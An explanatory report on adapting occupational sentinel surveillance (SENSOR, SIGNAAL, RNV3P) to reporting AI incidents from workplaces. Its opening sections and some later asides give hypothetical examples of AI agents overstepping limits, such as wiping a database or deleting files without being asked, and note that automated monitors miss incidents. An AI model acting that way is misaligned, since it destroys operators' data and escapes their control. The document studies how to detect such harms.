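# Reporting AI Incidents from the Workplace: Designs Based on Occupational Sentinel Surveillance

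## What sentinel surveillance is and why it is proposed for AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm that its developer never sees. A hospital clerk may notice that a summarising tool leaves allergies out of patients' notes, or an engineer may find that a coding assistant has deleted files without being asked to. Unless one of them tells someone outside the organisation, people at the next workplace to use the same product won't know about the problem. Occupational medicine has faced a similar problem for decades, because the people best placed to notice a dangerous dust or solvent are often the workers who breathe it and the doctors who treat them. One of its answers is sentinel surveillance, in which selected people report particular kinds of illness or injury to a central body, so that a few cases can reveal a hazard before it harms many people.

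A deployed AI system is one that people use for real tasks, outside its developer's tests. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Misaligned behaviour is action by an AI system that goes against what its developer or user intended, without an attacker having caused it. An agent that wipes a database to make an error message go away fits that definition. An agent that wipes it because a hacker slipped it instructions does not. (US federal guidance of October 2026 has a narrower term, "control incident", for significant uninstructed actions by which an agent compromises its operator's limits.)

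Developers usually monitor their AI systems after release in several layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast filters that screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that recheck whatever the filters flag, and software that periodically reviews the logs. This work is automated because no human staff could read that much traffic, but it misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Production incidents include slow or failed service as well as harmful output, so the figure does not measure how much misaligned behaviour the monitors miss. It does suggest that operators rely substantially on human reports, even when they control the machines. Some harms are also too diffuse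 for any developer or operator to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues argue that detecting these depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for adverse event reporting, a way for both developers and downstream users to tell government about harm after release. Its main argument is that companies know things about their products that regulators do not, and that pooled reports narrow the gap. It draws on models from other industries, including the confidential reporting system for US aviation. Sentinel surveillance is one way to set up such reporting, with chosen reporters, written criteria and an expectation that somebody will act on a single report.

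### The sentinel health event

Sentinel surveillance began in 1976, when David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School and several colleagues proposed judging medical care by counting the illnesses, disabilities and deaths that good care should have prevented. The paper's abstract, kept by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes conditions so plainly avoidable that one case would justify asking "Why did it happen?"

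Seven years later Rutstein and a group from NIOSH carried the method over to work. Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues (1984), in *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)*, a paper that first appeared in 1983, give polio as the example of an ordinary sentinel event: a case means that immunisation has broken down somewhere. They trace the approach to New York in the 1930s, where investigators pursued every maternal death in the city and a panel of obstetricians reviewed the facts. Maternal deaths then fell quickly. (Sulfa drugs, which treat the infections that killed many new mothers, arrived in the same decade, so the reviews cannot take all the credit.)

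Rutstein and colleagues defined an occupational sentinel health event as an unnecessary disease, disability or untimely death that is related to work and whose occurrence may prompt a study of the disease or the workplace, or serve as a warning that the job needs safer materials, engineering controls, protective equipment or medical care. More generally, a sentinel event is a preventable harm, and even one occurrence is a sign that a hazard is not under control.

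They then drew up a list of 50 conditions. For each one, the scientific literature had to document an agent that causes it, industries where people encounter that agent, and occupations that expose them to it. Each condition also needed a code in the international classification of diseases, so that a computer could find it in death certificates and hospital records. For example, the list links hemangiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer, to vinyl chloride and to the industry that turns vinyl chloride into plastic. Some conditions, such as asbestosis, rarely occur without exposure at work. Others, such as lung cancer, more often have other causes, and they are marked to show that the reader needs the patient's job history before drawing any conclusion.

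Mullan and Murthy (1991), in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events*, revised the list and brought it to 64 conditions. They reviewed 314 articles, accepted 106 and put another 85 "on hold" until better studies could confirm their findings. Many of the 85 were case reports, which went on hold if they described a single case or several cases from one workplace.

Requiring confirmation, as the 1991 rules do, is sensible for a reference list but works poorly for an alarm. For example, the list includes the liver cancer linked to vinyl chloride, which Creech and Johnson described in 1974 in a two-page paper about workers at one plant making polyvinyl chloride. Under the 1991 rules, a paper like that would have had to wait for confirmation if it stood alone. A centre that works only from the list can discover failures to control known hazards, but not hazards that nobody has yet written up.

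The limit is a little less strict in practice, because reports of a disease already on the list can show which exposures are causing it. Fine (1999), in *Surveillance and Occupational Health*, points to state systems in which reports of asthma, a listed disease, showed the importance of isocyanates and metalworking fluids, and reports of dermatitis showed that of fibre-reinforced plastics. Diseases that nobody has named are harder to find. EU-OSHA's *Methodologies to identify work-related diseases*, a review for the European Union's workplace safety agency, concludes that finding new work-related diseases may take additional instruments and that no single method is enough. The National Academies' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health* (2018), by a committee advising the US government, attributes the capacity to spot new hazards largely to individual case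 reports from employers, employees and medical bodies. Such reports can yield a signal, which is one or more reports suggesting a new but unconfirmed link between an exposure and a harm.

For AI, the equivalent of the three criteria would be something like a known model or product, a kind of business that uses it, and a task in which it goes wrong. Nobody has a settled list of these combinations. Sidhu and colleagues note that the field still lacks a standard classification of incidents, and a list compiled today would become more outdated with each new model. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to be good at detecting signals of new problems from the start, which the occupational list does worst.

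### From report to action

Public health agencies use the word "surveillance" to include the response to a hazard as well as its detection. Surveillance runs in a loop in which someone recognises a case and reports it to a surveillance centre, the centre analyses it, and someone acts to control the hazard. *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety* (Baker, Honchar and Fine, 1989) uses lead poisoning as an example. Finding one poisoned worker should lead to removing that worker from exposure, then testing co-workers' blood, then inspecting the site.

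Souza, Davis and Shire, in *Occupational and Environmental Health Surveillance*, describe a case in Massachusetts, where laboratories must report any adult whose blood lead reaches 15 micrograms per decilitre. Between 1999 and 2002 the state's registry received results of 64, 63 and 48 for three immigrant house painters who worked for the same company. The registry routinely calls the doctor who ordered the test and then the worker. According to the painters and their doctors, the employer had done no medical monitoring and told them nothing about the dangers of lead. The state gave the company a consultation and kept checking its progress. Three laboratory results were enough to find the employer because the registry had the staff to make the calls and the standing to approach the company.

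Sentinel surveillance often fails because doctors don't recognize occupational disease. Rutstein and colleagues cite a test in which 67 physicians on a lung pathology course, more than half of them certified pathologists, were shown a slide chosen as a straightforward case of asbestosis, and only six identified it. On mystery cases of non-occupational disease, the success rate was 75 to 80%. If most of these physicians missed a straightforward case, an ordinary doctor with no training in occupational disease will miss a good deal more.

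Reporting also fails, even where the law requires it. Most US states had reporting rules by 1989, but Baker and colleagues judged most of the programmes ineffective because doctors had strong reasons not to report, states seldom followed up cases, and nobody could be sure what to send without a clear case definition (the written criteria the centre uses to decide whether a report counts). EU-OSHA's *Alert and sentinel systems in OSH* describes a similar problem in Europe, where countries with reporting duties often have no system for actively finding and responding to cases. Underreporting, the gap between the events that happen and those that reach the centre, grows at every step before analysis begins.

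### Warning and counting

Souza and colleagues distinguish case-based surveillance, which is built to give warning, from population-based surveillance, which is built to count. Case-based surveillance looks for individual cases quickly and follows them up, and it can work with incomplete data. Population-based surveillance produces rates, so it needs either every case or a representative sample, along with the number of people, hours or systems exposed (the denominator).

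US records of deaths at work show the difference between counting cases and investigating them to prevent more. The National Academies describe a national census that uses death certificates, police reports, news stories and other sources to count the roughly 5,000 fatal injuries each year. The count is excellent, but its confidentiality rules prevent anyone from using it to protect the people still working at a particular site. A separate NIOSH programme pays a few states (seven in 2018) to investigate about 100 deaths a year in depth. These investigations can't produce a national rate, but they did lead to a nationwide alert about methylene chloride, a solvent that had killed people refinishing bathtubs.

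Even a clear trend in reports is hard to interpret without a denominator. Fine reports that a US programme collecting high blood-lead results recorded a small decline between 1993 and 1996. Exposure might have fallen, fewer people might have been working with lead, or the programme might have become worse at finding cases. Similarly, a doubling of AI incident reports could result from worse systems or from twice as many people using them.

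Outcome surveillance tracks injuries, illnesses and deaths, while hazard surveillance tracks exposures, such as how many workers handle a substance and at what concentration. Asbestos is the standard example used to argue for hazard surveillance. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades after exposure, and by then, as Souza and colleagues observe, the workplace responsible may no longer exist. A record of where employers are using asbestos now would allow someone to intervene before anyone is ill. But hazard surveillance is expensive. Fine notes that NIOSH had managed representative national hazard surveys only twice in 30 years, and the National Academies still found hazard surveillance "very limited" in 2018.

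Applied to AI, hazard surveillance would mean knowing which workplaces run which systems, on what tasks and with what permissions. Some AI harms are apparent within minutes, and for a deleted database, a prompt report is nearly as good as a record of exposure. Exposure records matter more for a hiring tool that marks down good candidates because, as with asbestos, years may pass before anyone sees the pattern. A near miss falls between exposure and harm. It is an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

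### How good a system is at finding cases

Three measures describe how well a surveillance system distinguishes cases from non-cases. Suppose 10,000 people work in a region's bakeries, and 100 of them have asthma from flour dust. Doctors report 90 of these workers to the surveillance centre, where investigators confirm that 60 have flour asthma and 30 have something else.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches: 60 of 100, or 60%.
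- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves alone: 9,870 of 9,900, or 99.7%.
- Predictive value positive is the share of reports that turn out to be right: 60 of 90, or about 67%.

A third of the reports are wrong despite a specificity of 99.7%, because healthy bakers far outnumber sick ones. The rarer the condition, the larger the share of false reports. If only 10 bakers had flour asthma and the doctors were just as accurate, they would report about 6 true cases and 30 false ones, and the predictive value would drop to about 17%. A search for rare, serious AI failures among millions of ordinary uses is likely to have the same problem.

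Low sensitivity matters less when the aim is warning. In its guidelines for evaluating surveillance, CDC, the US public health agency, also uses "sensitivity" to mean the ability to detect outbreaks. A system that catches one case in ten may still find the dangerous bakery if the cases it catches all come from there. However, CDC warns in a supplementary framework that investigating false alarms can be costly, and describes the usefulness of systems for early outbreak detection as not yet established.

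### Who reports

Most occupational sentinel systems rely on doctors. EU-OSHA describes these systems as pooling reports from many trained physicians or other trained experts, such as occupational nurses. The Belgian feasibility study *Epidemiological and performance indicators for occupational health services* adds that organisers should select these experts, called sentinel reporters, for their location, industry, specialty and ability to diagnose accurately. In SENSOR, the main US system of this type, selected doctors report selected diseases.

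Other systems rely on reports from employers. The main US survey of non-fatal injuries uses logs that the law requires employers to keep, so it misses injuries that workers don't report or employers don't record. Souza and colleagues mention immigrant workers in particular, who often do the most hazardous jobs and may fear reprisal or dismissal if they report an injury. Workers report for themselves mostly in household health surveys, which are useful for estimating totals but rarely point to a particular workplace. Worker-fed reporting, in which workers submit events themselves, is the less developed part of the field.

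The doctor's role in a sentinel system is important to the comparison with AI because the doctor investigates a complaint before reporting it. If a worker describes a cough that clears up at weekends, for example, the doctor asks about the job, orders a breathing test and rules out more common causes before deciding whether to report the case. Someone with training has therefore removed many of the false cases before they reach the centre. The doctor may also see patients from several employers, and so may notice a pattern that no single employer could.

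AI has no equivalent of the doctors who identify and report occupational illness. A worker who sees an agent do something strange is closer to the event than any doctor is to an exposure, but may have no way to tell misaligned behaviour from a badly worded instruction or an ordinary software fault. The closest equivalent to a medical test is the log of what the system did and what permissions it had. Sidhu and colleagues treat such logs as essential to working out the cause of an incident, but the reporting worker will often have no access to them because the employer or developer holds them. A surveillance centre for AI would therefore receive reports that had been screened less than those sent to an occupational one, and would have to do much of the sorting that doctors now do before they send a report.

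## SENSOR: selected diseases reported by selected doctors

NIOSH started SENSOR, the Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks, in 1987. By then some states had required doctors to report occupational diseases for more than 70 years, with little result. Freund, Seligman and colleagues, in *Mandatory Reporting of Occupational Diseases by Clinicians*, trace the rules back to 1913, when 15 states had some such requirement. A model state law from the US Public Health Service listed poisonings, including lead and mercury, and "any other disease or disability contracted as a result of" a person's job.

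A catch-all like that left doctors unsure what to report, and worries about lawsuits and patients' privacy discouraged them from reporting at all. Freund and colleagues cite a 1985 study that found 32 states with voluntary or mandatory reporting. Of these, 18 gathered more information about the cases they received, but only ten used the reports to intervene and only seven had published summaries. None had evaluated how often doctors reported.

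NIOSH created SENSOR to address these problems. The program replaced "any occupational disease" with a short list of diseases, gave doctors written guidance on what to report, and paid states to follow up.

### Ten state projects

NIOSH's original proposal, *SENSOR* (1987), combines a network of sentinel reporters, which could be individual doctors, clinics or laboratories, with a surveillance centre, usually in the state health department.

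NIOSH funded seven state projects in 1987 and three more in early 1988. The ten states were California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Oregon, Texas and Wisconsin. NIOSH offered them six target conditions:

- silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust
- occupational asthma
- pesticide poisoning
- lead poisoning
- carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve in the wrist causes pain and numbness in the hand
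- noise-induced hearing loss

Each state took on only one or two of these at the start.

In *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety*, Edward Baker, then NIOSH's deputy director, describes the response to a confirmed case as the heart of the system. The response follows the same order as the lead-poisoning example. Health officials offer the patient help that might improve their health or slow the disease, consider screening co-workers, and then look for the cause at the worksite and recommend ways to remove it. Health departments mostly have to persuade employers to make these changes, because regulators handle enforcement. Baker expected the centres to bring together a state's health and labour departments, which in some places worked in relative isolation.

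### Choosing what to report

In the same volume, Thomas Matte, Baker and Patricia Honchar give six criteria for choosing target conditions.

- **National importance.** The condition should be common or severe enough to justify the effort. Doctors are also more likely to see the point of reporting it.
- **Attribution to work.** The centre has to be able to link an individual case to a job with reasonable confidence. Silicosis looks distinctive enough to do this by itself, lead poisoning shows up in a blood test, and carpal tunnel syndrome needs a job history.
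- **Short to medium latency.** If the disease appears soon after the exposure, the workplace is probably still open and the hazard is still there to fix.
- **No other data source.** A worker with asthma may never go to hospital or claim compensation, so a doctor's report could be the only record.
- **Reversibility.** If the condition can improve once exposure stops, the response helps the patient as well as the co-workers.
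- **A feasible way to prevent it.** Matte and his co-authors give stress-related symptoms as an example of a problem that is harder to prevent, which makes finding cases less useful.

A condition didn't have to meet all six criteria. Silicosis can take many years to develop and the scarring is permanent, so it does poorly on the latency and reversibility criteria. NIOSH chose it anyway, partly because a plant that harmed someone years ago may still be running with the same poor dust controls.

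The criteria apply fairly well to AI, though nobody has tested them on AI incidents. An agent that deletes a company's files would be a good target for reporting because the harm appears quickly, logs can tie it to the agent, and restricting the agent's permissions would prevent a repeat. A chatbot that slowly makes its users worse at their jobs would be a poor target, at least at first, because a single report could hardly show that the chatbot was the cause.

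Like the 1983 list, SENSOR's list leaves out unfamiliar problems, so Matte and his co-authors wanted doctors to keep telling health departments informally about suspicious clusters, symptoms and exposures. They expected regular reporting to build the contacts that make these informal reports likely. But they considered finding new causes of disease a secondary role for SENSOR.

### Carpal tunnel syndrome: one disease, two sets of criteria

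SENSOR gives doctors a deliberately loose reporting guideline, and the surveillance centre uses a stricter case definition to decide which reports count as cases. NIOSH's criteria for carpal tunnel syndrome illustrate both.

Under the guideline, a doctor should report a patient who has symptoms or signs compatible with carpal tunnel syndrome and a relevant work history. Any one of these is enough for the work history:

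- tasks with repetitive or forceful hand movements, or awkward hand positions
- frequent use of vibrating tools
- frequent or prolonged pressure on the wrist or the base of the palm
- co-workers who do similar tasks and have similar symptoms
- symptoms that get worse on workdays or ease on days off

The centre's case definition requires the patient to have pain, numbness, tingling or reduced feeling in the part of the hand that the median nerve serves (roughly the thumb, the next two fingers and half of the ring finger). The symptoms must have lasted at least a week or come back several times, and a clinician must have ruled out other causes, such as a trapped nerve in the neck.

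There must also be objective findings from either a physical examination or an electrical test. The examination counts if tapping the wrist or holding it fully bent for a minute causes tingling, or if the patient has less feeling when pricked with a pin. The electrical test counts if it shows that the nerve works poorly across the wrist.

Finally, there must be evidence that work is responsible. The evidence is usually that the person's job involved risky hand movements, vibrating tools or pressure on the wrist before the symptoms began, but the timing of symptoms or similar cases among co-workers also count.

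Suppose a woman who sews garments tells her doctor that her thumb and first two fingers tingle at night and feel better on holiday. She meets the reporting guideline, so the doctor sends a report without ordering any tests. The centre then calls to ask about the examination. If bending her wrist for a minute brings on the tingling, and the doctor has ruled out other causes, the centre counts her as a case.

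If the examination is normal and nobody has tested the nerve, she doesn't meet the case definition. She may still have the disease, since NIOSH warns doctors that an examination can be normal in people who have it. The report isn't wasted either. NIOSH recommends that the centre ask how many employees do the same job and how many have similar symptoms. If five other machinists have numb fingers, there is good reason to visit the factory whether or not the first woman counts as a case. (For surveys within a workplace, NIOSH accepts a simpler definition that drops the objective findings.)

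The two sets of criteria differ because doctors and centres have different jobs. A family doctor may see a work-related case only occasionally, and a long list of requirements would put them off reporting it. Matte and his co-authors therefore tell states not to use the case definition to discourage reports of "non-cases", and ask them to collect missing details themselves. The centre needs stricter criteria so that a case in Ohio means the same as a case in Texas. Matte and his co-authors give malaria as an example. Changing the criteria for a case helped officials recognise that the disease had disappeared from the southern states, probably before a DDT spraying programme began.

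Neither set of criteria is suitable for deciding on treatment or compensation. Treatment can harm a patient, so doctors tend to wait until they are fairly sure of a diagnosis. A surveillance centre's criteria can reasonably be looser than a clinic's, because co-workers would remain exposed while the centre waited for the same certainty. Compensation depends on state law and on the separate question of who should pay. Matte and his co-authors note that a diagnosis of occupational disease may itself put a worker's job at risk.

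The same separation would be useful for AI incidents. A centre could classify an event as misaligned behaviour based on logs and a worker's account, without deciding whether the developer or the employer was liable. If every classification were also a finding of fault, companies would have a strong reason to dispute each one.

### SENSOR-Pesticides

The best-developed branch of SENSOR covers sudden illness and injury from pesticides. NIOSH and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fund it jointly (Calvert, 2016, *Recent Findings and Impacts from the Sensor-Pesticides Program*). Manufacturers test pesticides before selling them, much as developers test AI systems before release. In a presentation, EPA (2021) describes the pesticide testing as "not comprehensive", and reports from the field help find the hazards it misses.

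Pesticide poisoning is hard to confirm because a headache or a rash has many possible causes, so SENSOR-Pesticides grades its cases instead of sorting them into true and false. Under CDC's *Case Definition for Acute Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury Cases*, state investigators score each report on the evidence for exposure, for a health effect, and for a causal link between them. The combination of scores determines the grade.

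| Grade | Exposure | Health effect | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | Corroborated, for example by a laboratory result or a trained observer | Two or more new signs or test results from a health professional | Fits what is known about the pesticide |
| Probable | Corroborated, if the health evidence is weaker; otherwise a written or verbal report | Signs or test results, if the exposure evidence is weaker; otherwise symptoms or a bare diagnosis | Fits what is known |
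| Possible | Written or verbal report only | Two or more reported symptoms, or a diagnosis without details | Fits what is known |
| Suspicious | Either level of evidence | Either level of evidence | Too little is known about the pesticide to judge |

States send reports in all four grades to the national system. They can also record reports as unlikely, unrelated or lacking information, but they don't send those on.

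Suppose a fruit picker reports that spray drifted over from the next field and that she had nausea and a headache within the hour. No doctor saw her and nobody took a sample. If the product is known to cause those symptoms, her account alone is enough to classify the case as "possible" and include it in the national count. If an inspector later finds residue on the leaves, the case becomes "probable". It would be "definite" if a health professional had also recorded two abnormal signs, meaning effects they observed themselves.

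This is a useful precedent for reporting by workers, since it shows that an official system can accept a worker's uncorroborated account and record how strong the evidence is. The picker's case still depends on existing toxicology. There is much less knowledge of that kind about AI, so many sound reports about AI systems would probably be graded "suspicious". That grade exists for harms that scientists can't yet explain, and dropping it would remove many of the reports most likely to reveal something new. States differ in how they present the grade. The Washington State Department of Health's *Case Classification for Acute Pesticide-Related Illness or Injury* applies the word "confirmed" only to definite, probable and possible cases, not to suspicious ones.

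Investigators rate severity on a separate scale, and only for cases in the four reportable grades. The most serious level is death. High-severity cases are life-threatening and usually involve a hospital stay and more than five days away from work or normal activity. Moderate cases generally need treatment and involve three to five days away, with no lasting disability. Low-severity cases, such as irritated skin or eyes, typically clear up without treatment. Because severity is rated separately from certainty, a centre can urgently investigate a death that is only possibly due to a pesticide and leave a definite but trivial rash for later.

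Of 3,271 poisonings among agricultural workers between 1998 and 2005, 87% were of low severity, 12% moderate and 0.6% high.

*Acute Occupational Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury* (2016) covers 12 states from 2007 to 2011. The states recorded 2,606 cases, including two deaths, according to The Synergist's *NIOSH: Data Underestimate Illnesses, Injuries Caused by Pesticides Exposure*. That is about 43 cases per state per year, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. Agricultural workers fell ill at 37 times the rate of other workers.

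The caseload stays small partly because many states exclude disinfectant cases. US law treats disinfectants as pesticides, but CDC does not routinely collect these cases because the number of reports could overwhelm a state's system. An AI centre would similarly have to decide whether to collect reports of everyday errors, such as chatbots making up facts.

### What the pesticide reports led to

A 2005 case shows the benefit of pooling reports across states. Three migrant farm workers living in the same part of Florida had babies with birth defects within eight weeks of each other. Pesticides were an obvious possible cause, but one of the mothers had not been working in Florida during the critical weeks of her pregnancy. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Fact Sheet Highlights Pesticide Poisoning Monitoring Program* (2011) describes how SENSOR-Pesticides brought the states together and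 they found that all three women had worked for the same tomato grower during those weeks, two in Florida and one in North Carolina. Investigators could not establish that pesticides had caused the defects, and three cases are usually too few to prove a cause.

The clearest regulatory effect came in September 2015, when EPA made the first major revision in 20 years to the Worker Protection Standard, its rules for reducing farm workers' exposure to pesticides. CDC's *Pesticide Illness and Injury Surveillance* notes that the revised rules cite SENSOR-Pesticides findings extensively. EPA used the findings again in 2016, when it tightened training and certification requirements for people who apply the most hazardous pesticides. CDC also credits the programme with changes to product labels and with new state laws in California, Florida and North Carolina.

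CDC is describing its own programme here, and the citation doesn't prove that EPA would have acted differently without the data. But EPA did at least use the case reports in making a rule, and most of the older state reporting systems didn't achieve even that. The new farm worker rules came 28 years after SENSOR began, though action on a single product or workplace can come much sooner.

Other branches have had results too. Michigan State University's *Decimation of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH)*, a 2025 newsletter from the team that runs Michigan's SENSOR project, lists among the project's successes a 50% fall in silica use by the state's abrasive-blasting employers.

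### Where SENSOR falls short

Better guidelines alone do not make doctors report. In early 1988 California's SENSOR team surveyed 1,698 health-care providers in Santa Clara County who were likely to see patients with carpal tunnel syndrome. Cummings, Maizlish and colleagues report in *Current Trends Occupational Disease Surveillance* (1989) that the 515 who replied had treated 7,214 patients with the syndrome in 1987 and thought that 3,413 of these cases might be work-related. California already required doctors to report every suspected occupational illness, yet the state had received only 71 reports of work-related carpal tunnel syndrome from the county in 1986.

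The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and some patients probably saw several providers and were counted more than once. But 70% of the providers never replied, so the true number of cases could be even higher. Even if the survey had counted every patient five times, doctors would have reported only about one case in ten. These doctors had recognised the cases as possibly work-related, so the failure was in reporting them.

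Laboratories are more dependable reporters than doctors, because they can report a test result without a doctor suspecting that the patient's job is the cause. Freund and colleagues note that New York's registry of heavy-metal poisoning took all its cases from laboratories and received 2,247 reports of raised blood lead in 1986. The reports covered 1,002 adults, so the registry had to match repeat tests to the same person before it could count people. Automatic reports from AI logs would need similar matching, since one fault could trigger thousands of alerts.

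Follow-up at the worksite has been uneven. By 2004, research had found that very few people with work-related carpal tunnel syndrome in the highest-risk industries said their employer had changed the equipment or the work environment, so identifying them had evidently done little to protect their coworkers.

Coverage is also limited to some states. SENSOR began in ten, and by August 2026 the pesticide branch listed 13. CDC funds pesticide surveillance in only six of them: California, Illinois, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Washington. The other seven get technical support but no money. This weakness was foreseeable, because a 1988 paper, *Sentinel event notification system for occupational risks*, had already described joint state and federal support as essential to keeping SENSOR going within a state.

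### The 2025 cuts

The federal half of that support nearly disappeared in 2025. On April 1 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIOSH, put most of the institute's staff on leave and scheduled their dismissal for the summer. Michigan Public (2025) reported planned losses of 900 or more people, over 90% of the workforce.

HHS reinstated the first 328 employees in May, largely in response to a coal miner's lawsuit and objections from several members of Congress. A federal judge also ruled that HHS had no authority to dismantle the programme that screens coal miners for lung disease, and ordered its full restoration. SENSOR-Pesticides had no such protection. NRDC, an environmental group that supported lawsuits against the cuts, lists it among the programmes lost in *Attacks on the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health Threaten Workers*, along with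 the experts who helped states train medical staff to diagnose and treat pesticide poisoning. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump Team Derailed Corporate America's Most Valuable Consultant* reports that later that spring the administration proposed a budget that would have cut NIOSH's funding by about 80%.

This soon affected the states. Michigan State University warned that it would have to severely cut back its tracking of work-related injury and illness unless it found new money. It also stopped printing the newsletter it had been mailing out, which was one of the ways the project reminded doctors to report.

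In January 2026 HHS revoked the remaining layoff notices, as a spokesperson confirmed to Healthcare Dive. UCSF, the University of California's health campus in San Francisco, reported that about 873 positions were restored and that Congress had given NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, notes that the reinstatement covered only people who had not already retired, taken a buyout or found another job.

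Some surveillance has resumed. In August 2026 NIOSH published new findings on black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) reports that the disease affected 32% of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia, more than 60% above the rate in NIOSH's previous report, in 2018.

It is harder to tell how well SENSOR has recovered. CDC's *State Occupational Safety and Health Surveillance Program*, a web page updated in August 2026, lists 23 funded states and 13 in the pesticide programme. However, CDC's experts last reviewed the page in January 2025, before the cuts, so it is weak evidence that all 13 are fully active. The seven states without federal pesticide money may have suffered most from the loss of NIOSH staff, because they received staff time instead.

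The state grants are also uncertain. The last five-year round ran from 2021 to 2026. NIOSH had expected to fund 30 states but funded 23, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Background Information* (2026). The next round was due to begin in 2026, but CDC's *State Occupational Safety and Health Surveillance Program (U60)*, a funding forecast from July 2026, gives an estimated start date of July 1, 2027. Unless NIOSH extends the old grants, states will have to fund the work themselves until then or lay off the people who call doctors and visit worksites.

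## SIGNAAL, RNV3P and THOR: finding diseases that are on no list

SENSOR starts from a list of known diseases, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Many of Europe's official registers have the same limit, because they exist to decide who gets compensation. *Application of Pharmacovigilance Methods in Occupational Health Surveillance* (Bonneterre, Bicout and De Gaudemaris, 2012) points out that an insurer's register covers combinations of disease and exposure that are already known. University doctors and researchers in several countries therefore set up separate networks.

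Palmen (2016), in *Early warning systems to detect new and emerging risks in Europe*, reports on a questionnaire that RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, sent to 51 European countries. Of the 23 that replied, seven had a system designed to detect new risks from chemicals at work. Ten had systems built around compensation that could also take reports of new risks. Seven, including Germany and Poland, had nothing suitable. (Belgium and Spain had both kinds of system, and the Czech Republic was preparing one.)

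Networks look for unknown hazards in two main ways. In SIGNAAL, in the Netherlands and Belgium, experts judge reports one at a time. In RNV3P, in France, researchers search tens of thousands of patient records for diseases that turn up unusually often with a particular exposure. The main purpose of THOR, in the United Kingdom, is instead to estimate how common work-related diseases are and whether they are becoming more common.

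### SIGNAAL: experts judge one report at a time

SIGNAAL is a website where doctors can report a patient's illness if they suspect it has a new cause at work. The Netherlands Centre for Occupational Diseases and the University of Leuven in Belgium host it. In *SIGNAAL, nieuwe gezondheidsrisico's uit de praktijk*, Lenderink and Godderis (2016) argue that learning from single cases matters most for new risks, where doctors suspect a cause at work but know little or nothing about it.

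When RIVM described SIGNAAL in 2014 as a step towards a full system, its website existed but the group of Dutch occupational physicians, toxicologists and hygienists who would evaluate the reports did not. EU-OSHA's *Alert and sentinel systems*, a study of SIGNAAL once it was running, describes a panel of Belgian and Dutch specialists who review what doctors send in.

*Vroegsignalering van potentiële nieuwe beroepsziekten met het SIGNAAL meldingssysteem*, a 2026 poster by Noteboom, Coenen and colleagues, describes how SIGNAAL handled a recent case. A worker had lung complaints after exposure to dust from grinding plastic, and a report of the case reached SIGNAAL during the pilot of a redesigned version, SIGNAAL 2.0.

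The process starts with an online form. A report can concern any of these:

- a new combination of work and illness
- a known illness in a new kind of work or a new industry
- a work-related condition that is still little known

When Palmen surveyed the Belgian side of SIGNAAL, only occupational physicians (doctors who specialise in health at work) could fill in the form.

Next, someone searches the scientific literature for earlier descriptions of the link. Palmen notes that this often turns up a risk that was once known but that professionals have forgotten. Such a report is still useful, even though it hasn't revealed a new disease. The reporting doctor gets an explanation for the patient's illness, and the centre learns that other doctors may be missing the same link.

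A specialist in occupational disease then assesses the case. Palmen describes how experts in systems like this one discuss whether the exposure could have caused the illness, and ask around for similar cases that would strengthen the evidence. SIGNAAL 2.0 sorts each report into one of four categories:

- an occupational disease that is already known
- a probable new occupational disease
- a possible new occupational disease, with advice to investigate further
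- no direct evidence of a new occupational disease

The plastic-dust case came out as a probable new disease. Another pilot report concerned a waste-processing worker with psittacosis, a lung infection that people usually catch from birds, and this one came out as possible. Psittacosis itself is well known, so the open question is whether people can catch it by handling waste. (SENSOR-Pesticides grades only the evidence that a pesticide made someone ill, while these categories also take account of how new the link is.)

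The doctor who sent the report hears the result. The assessment may also lead to a guideline change or further research. According to EU-OSHA, the panel's review can result in different levels of alert and trigger preventive action. RIVM planned to pass the experts' evaluations on to Modernet, an international network of professionals who study new risks at work, so that members in other countries could look for the same problem.

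Noteboom and colleagues don't report what happened afterwards at either workplace. They interviewed users of the old portal before redesigning it, then ran a pilot to test whether the new one was practical. Users liked the simpler procedures for reporting and assessment. The pilot brought in nine reports, too few to show that SIGNAAL 2.0 finds new diseases sooner than its predecessor, let alone that it prevents any. A follow-up project aims to improve the portal and widen its use, and the team is looking for occupational health experts to help.

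Palmen describes spontaneous reporting as fairly cheap and able to cover the whole working population, though it depends on doctors being willing to report. Judging single reports works best for rare and serious illnesses. Early warning systems have identified silicosis in textile workers who sandblasted jeans and lung scarring in people who made flat-panel displays with indium tin oxide. Silicosis is so unexpected in the textile industry that one case would justify a visit to the factory. A panel could learn much less from one warehouse worker with back pain, because many people have back pain for other reasons.

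A panel could assess reports about AI in much the same way, but its literature search would often find nothing, because few researchers study how a particular model fails in a particular job. Its advantage over a medical panel would be that engineers can often run an AI system on a copy of the same task to see whether the failure recurs, whereas doctors can seldom re-create an exposure safely. Engineers can do this only while the same version is available, and a failure that happens once in a thousand runs might take thousands of runs to reproduce.

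### RNV3P: searching a clinic database

In RNV3P, the French National Occupational Diseases Surveillance and Prevention Network, doctors who want to know whether work has made a patient ill refer the patient to an occupational disease centre in a university hospital. A specialist there judges the link between the disease and the patient's exposures, regardless of compensation rules, and records the disease and exposures in standard codes.

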